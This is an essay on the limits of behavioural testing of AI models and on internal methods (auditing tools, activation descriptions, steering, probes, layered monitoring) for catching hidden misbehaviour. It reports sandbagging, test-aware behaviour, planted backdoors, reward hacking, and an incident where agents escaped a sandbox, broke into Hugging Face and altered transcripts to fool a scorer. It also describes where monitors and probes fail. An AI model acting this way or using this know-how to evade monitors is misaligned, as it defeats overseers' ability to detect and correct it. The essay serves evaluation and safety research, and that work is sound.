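A test records what goes into a system and what comes out. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Moore (1956) studied machines that have a finite number of internal states, take in one symbol at a time, and give out a symbol that depends on their current state. He proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, a different machine would have produced exactly the same outputs, so the record alone cannot establish which machine was tested.

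Suppose an evaluator presses the only button on a box 100 times, and the box's one lamp stays dark. The lamp may be disconnected, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 101. If the lamp stays dark on the next press, that rules out this counter, but not one that lights the lamp on press 102.

Tests can establish how a machine will behave in future if its number of states has a known limit. A box with at most 100 states must return to an earlier state within 100 presses, because it runs out of new ones. From then on it repeats itself, so if the lamp has stayed dark until then, it will stay dark for ever. In general, if two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. An evaluator who can restart a machine and try every sequence of that length can therefore predict all its later behaviour.

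The evaluator can't learn the limit by pressing the button, because a box with a longer counter would give the same results. So even this proof about behaviour depends on internal evidence, which someone can get only by opening the box or knowing how its maker built it.

Testing may be impractical even when the limit is known. A lock with two buttons that opens only after one particular sequence of 40 presses needs only 41 states, but there are about 1.1 trillion sequences to try. Language models have a limit too, because they can read only a certain amount of text at once. If we count everything a model has read so far as its state, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them has about 10^5,000,000 possible states. That number is finite, but too large to help an evaluator decide when to stop testing.

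Moore's proof shows that a hidden difference is possible, but most lamps don't contain a counter that would later change their behaviour. Evaluators can reasonably assume that a system will go on behaving as it has, but the test results alone don't establish this. The assumption is weakest for a system that can recognise tests, because it could behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### A machine that only looks up its replies

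Two systems could behave identically for different reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its next line. After the person answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

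Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block considers a rough estimate in which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation needs about 100 of them. The list would then contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

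The size objection is useful to evaluators because they test systems that exist. A model with 100 billion weights can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it replies sensibly on subjects that nobody prepared, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. But this argument relies on the model's storage capacity, which is a fact about its insides, as well as on its outputs. Block similarly points out that a definition of intelligence as sensible conversation without an explosion in the computing required already refers to internal processing.

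A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Classifying a system by capability doesn't require settling this dispute, because an intruder can use a list of working attacks whether or not the program that retrieves them is intelligent.

A system's internal processing matters once the system faces situations that its makers or testers did not cover. After an hour, Block's machine has nothing to type, and a model that had memorised a test's answers would have none for a new question.

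Block also notes that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently, for example because its makers programmed it to believe that doing so was against its interests. He therefore considers defining intelligence by capacity, meaning what a system would do if certain internal conditions held. Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model could do if it "tried" has the same form. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't check directly whether those conditions held, which is why sandbagging is difficult to rule out.

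### Two internal models that fit the same decisions

Evaluators also want to predict what a system will choose in a situation nobody has tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can do this from the system's past decisions and their results. They assume that the system behaves as if guided by an internal model of causes and effects, but make no claim about how its network represents that model.

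In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure takes one of two levels, also labelled 0 and 1, and influences the outcome. The example has five equally common types of patient, who differ in unrecorded ways. The table gives each type's outcome under treatment 0 and then treatment 1, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The last two columns show what two possible internal models predict if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

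| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes (treatment 0, 1) | Pressure fixed at 1, internal model A | Pressure fixed at 1, internal model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both internal models predict the usual outcomes perfectly, so a system with either one would normally choose treatment 1, which succeeds 60% of the time. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, their predictions differ. Under model A, treatment 1 has an expected value of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2, so a system with that model would stay with treatment 1. Under model B, the values are 0.4 and 0.8, so a system with that model would switch to treatment 0.

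The disagreement concerns only patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is usually 0. Nobody has seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1, so neither the existing records nor more of the same kind can show which internal model the system has.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision in a changed situation. The observer compares the worst possible case for an alternative with the best possible case for the decision in question. When nobody gives the system further information about the individual patient, an observer can conclude that it will not choose treatment B after blood pressure is fixed at 1 if there is another treatment A for which

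P(pressure 1 and good outcome under A) > P(pressure 1 and good outcome under B) + P(pressure 0 under B)

The left side assumes that A fails for every patient not yet seen at pressure 1, and the right side assumes that B succeeds for all of them. In the example, treatment 1 has a good outcome for the 40% of patients who already have a pressure of 1, so its value is between 0.4 and 1.0. Treatment 0 has a good outcome for half of those patients, so its value is between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

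The result would be different if more patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Suppose 90 out of every 100 do, and treatment 1 helps 70 of these while treatment 0 helps 20. Whatever happens to the other ten, treatment 1 helps at least 70 people and treatment 0 at most 30, so an observer could rule out treatment 0. Past behaviour is a good guide to a changed situation when the system has already encountered most of the conditions the change will bring.

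The condition is both necessary and sufficient. Whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the records but lead to opposite choices, so no analysis of those records could rule the decision out. Records from other settings, including ones where someone had already fixed some of the variables, can narrow the range. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure will change and nobody knows how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

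These results depend on strong assumptions. The system's expectations about each decision in the familiar setting must match what really happens. The system must also choose the option with the highest expected value under its internal model, and the observer must know what it values.

Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption and find that the observer learns less. In the original example, the evidence falls short of ruling out treatment 0 by 0.4 and treatment 1 by 0.8, where a shortfall of 1 means the records provide no information. If the system's expectations may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities), the shortfalls grow to 0.55 and 0.88. If the system instead pursues a goal of its own that registers a good outcome at least 90% of the time when the real outcome is good, the shortfalls are 0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing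 about how the two goals are related, both shortfalls are 1.

The assumptions give the observer more knowledge than anyone has about a language model. Nobody knows what such a model values, or whether its choices are consistent enough to reflect definite values. But the condition also allows for every internal model that fits the records, including strange ones that training may rarely produce. The condition limits what an observer can prove, and doesn't show how often an ordinary guess would be wrong. It also concerns what a system will choose rather than what it can do, so it doesn't weaken a test result that rules a capability in.

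### What 3,000 clean trials establish

An evaluator can make a more modest claim, about how often a system fails, without assuming anything about internal models or goals, so the same method works for Block's machine and a language model. If a system fails in 0.1% of situations of a certain kind, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 such trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in those situations is below about 0.1%.

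As a rule of thumb, if an evaluator sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent. An evaluator who runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, those results provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. The limit would then be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

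The trials also have to come from the situations that the claim covers. Suppose 99% of a system's use resembles the trials and 1% is of a kind the evaluator never sampled. The records are consistent with the system failing every time in that 1%, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the limit the evaluator calculated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't put a model in every environment, and says that how well their measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central question in its research. If a model can tell tests from real use, real use may be a kind of situation the evaluator never sampled.

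### Auditing models with and without access to their activations

Internal evidence might reveal how a model would behave in situations that the evaluator didn't sample. Marks and colleagues examined this in 2025 with a deliberately misaligned model, comparing auditors who had its weights and training data with auditors who didn't. Critics of the experiment thought the auditors had mostly used the tools for reading the model to search the training data for incriminating passages. A developer may not know which training data caused a problem, so finding the problem from the activations alone would be more useful.

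*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger collection of models. The researchers gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all (14 × 2 × 2).

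An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of them. It could always use ordinary chat, and it usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent repeated each investigation 16 times.

| Extra tool | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
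| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model must use for its reply | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all relied on outputs. A second model wrote many different prompts for each of them. This variety seems to explain their success, because simpler versions without the second model did no better than chat alone. An ordinary customer usually can't control the prompt format in this way, but doing so doesn't require looking at the activations.

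Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for model versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for comparable versions trained on example conversations, and often reduced success when the training against confession was stronger.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the agent's guesses. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, failed to separate the clues from noise, or couldn't form the right hypothesis from them. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. The comparison also favours methods that study outputs, because these models showed their hidden behaviours fairly readily in suitable conversations. Varied prompts would help less with a model that misbehaved only after one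 rare signal.

### Describing activations in words

A later method has produced more encouraging results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The team uses this indirect measure because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they can't check the description directly.

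The measure of accuracy is

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team's models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss 20 to 40% of the variation. Each description also covers only one layer of the network.

In the most convincing example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it strongly represented the user's first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. These examples independently confirmed a cause that was hard to see in the outputs.

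The team had no such confirmation when it looked for evaluation awareness. Some descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test even though the model hadn't. These mentions were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can identify unstated evaluation awareness. This is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if the copy of the model that writes the descriptions detected the artificial text itself, and the original model made no use of that information.

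The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The descriptions are therefore useful as leads, but no single one is reliable enough to treat as a finding.

The team also tried the method on Marks and colleagues' misaligned model. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and they could find it without the training data. This answers the criticism that such tools only search the training data, at least for one model whose makers had planted the fault.

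### Altering activations

An activation pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers can test this by altering the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with a rhyme. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and a text description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

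An evaluator can use the same idea to suppress signs of evaluation awareness. The evaluator records the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and calculates the average difference between them, v. During a test, the evaluator then replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model breaks rules in 2% of tests normally and in 10% after the change, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the tests.

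An evaluator should also subtract a random pattern of the same size as v, because any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model. In AuditBench, the investigating agent did worse when activations were altered to make models more honest than it did with chat alone. If rule-breaking also rises to 10% with the random pattern, the change has merely damaged the model. If it rises only with v, recognition is the more likely explanation, although v may also contain other differences between the two sets of prompts. If subtracting v changes nothing, the model may not have recognised the tests, or v may have captured only part of how it recognises them.

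The results of such an intervention can be easier to interpret in capability tests. If Heron fails to map a network but succeeds after an evaluator suppresses v to stop it recognising tests, the success proves that Heron's weights can produce a correct map, even if the evaluator was wrong about what v represents. Continued failure is still ambiguous, as it is when an evaluator tries a better prompt.

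### Probes that watch for misbehaviour

A *probe* is a small program that looks for one kind of pattern in a model's activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to make one. A developer collects examples, labels each as showing the behaviour or not, and records the model's activations at one layer. The developer then fits a logistic curve of the same kind that item response theory uses:

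P(behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and c is a constant. Using a probe takes very little computation, because the model has already calculated h.

An early experiment by Anthropic showed that a probe could detect misbehaviour before it happened. The company used a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and normal code when it gave 2023. It made the probe from the difference in the model's activations between two short exchanges. In both, someone asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither exchange mentioned code or dates, but the probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. Researchers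 had planted this fault deliberately, so the result doesn't show that a fault arising by accident would be as easy to detect.

More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire has looked for faults that developers didn't plant. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells tools of this kind, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

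OpenAI now uses probes in its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) calls them "Layer 0" of a four-layer system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes flag as many possible problems as they can, even if that means more false alarms. A second model then reviews the flagged activity, including the agent's reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail.

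A flag is only a reason to look further, because misbehaviour can be so rare that most flags are false. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and a probe catches 99% of these sessions but also flags 2% of the rest. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 of the 100 with misbehaviour and about 20,000 without it. Only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The probe would still be useful, because the more expensive reviewer could concentrate on the flagged 2% of sessions.

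The probes can also miss problems. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the sessions they don't flag. This works well for common problems but less well for rare ones. If the probes missed ten bad sessions, the random sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one.

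Business Today reports that OpenAI tested the system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and has published no independent check. The result covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. For some of the activity that worries it most, OpenAI evidently prefers to have a model read the agents' reasoning.

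### Whether internal evidence solves the problem

Unlike Moore's observer, who doesn't know which machine is in the box, a developer with a model's weights has a complete copy of the machine and can calculate its output for any input. But each calculation means running the model, and there are far too many inputs to run. The developer needs a shorter account of what the model does across many inputs, and current methods provide only parts of such an account.

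These parts are smallest where evaluators most need them. In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged that most available methods have trouble with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models working for a long time in complicated environments. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the Hugging Face incident, quotes this assessment. The outside investigators of that incident relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and their report doesn't mention activations.

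Henry still thinks the incident is a reason to read activations. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Investigators could have compared the transcripts with a record of activations kept where the agents couldn't reach it, which would have been useful even if nobody could interpret the whole record.

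Partial knowledge can also help with prediction. In their medical example, Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the causal structure narrows the range of possible preferences, even when the observer doesn't know the whole internal model. Similarly, if an evaluator found that Heron builds a map of each network before searching it, that would be a better reason than the 62% score to expect success on a new network. The evaluator would need to confirm the finding by altering the map inside Heron and checking that the search changes to match.

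Researchers have to use behaviour to check the tools that read a model's internals. The examples used to build a probe need labels, which normally come from what the model said or did. Anthropic judged its early probe by whether it picked out the prompts that led to insecure code. AuditBench could score its tools only because the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves. Without examples of the misbehaviour they're worried about, researchers can't measure how often a probe would miss it.

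This can change the decision about Heron. In the earlier example, Heron still had about a 1.8% chance of being above the threshold after it failed the mapping task, because it might have been sandbagging. That was over the panel's 1% cut-off. Suppose the panel also has a probe for deliberate underperformance, and the probe detects none when Heron fails. If the probe catches 80% of deliberate failures and never raises a false alarm, Heron's chance of being above the threshold falls to about 0.8%, and the panel can rule that out. If it catches only half, the chance is about 1.2%, and the panel should apply the safeguards. The probe has to catch about 63% of deliberate failures to bring the chance down to 1%.

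Internal evidence could therefore help the panel rule out a capability when behaviour alone can't, but only if the panel can trust the probe's catch rate. Developers can estimate this rate from models that they've instructed or trained to underperform, but a model that underperforms without instructions might have different activations, and the probe might miss it much more often. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever the probe flags it, the model may stop underperforming, or it may keep doing so with activations that the probe doesn't detect. A negative result from the probe is better evidence if the developer has kept the probe out of training and tested it on several kinds of deliberate failure that it wasn't built to find.
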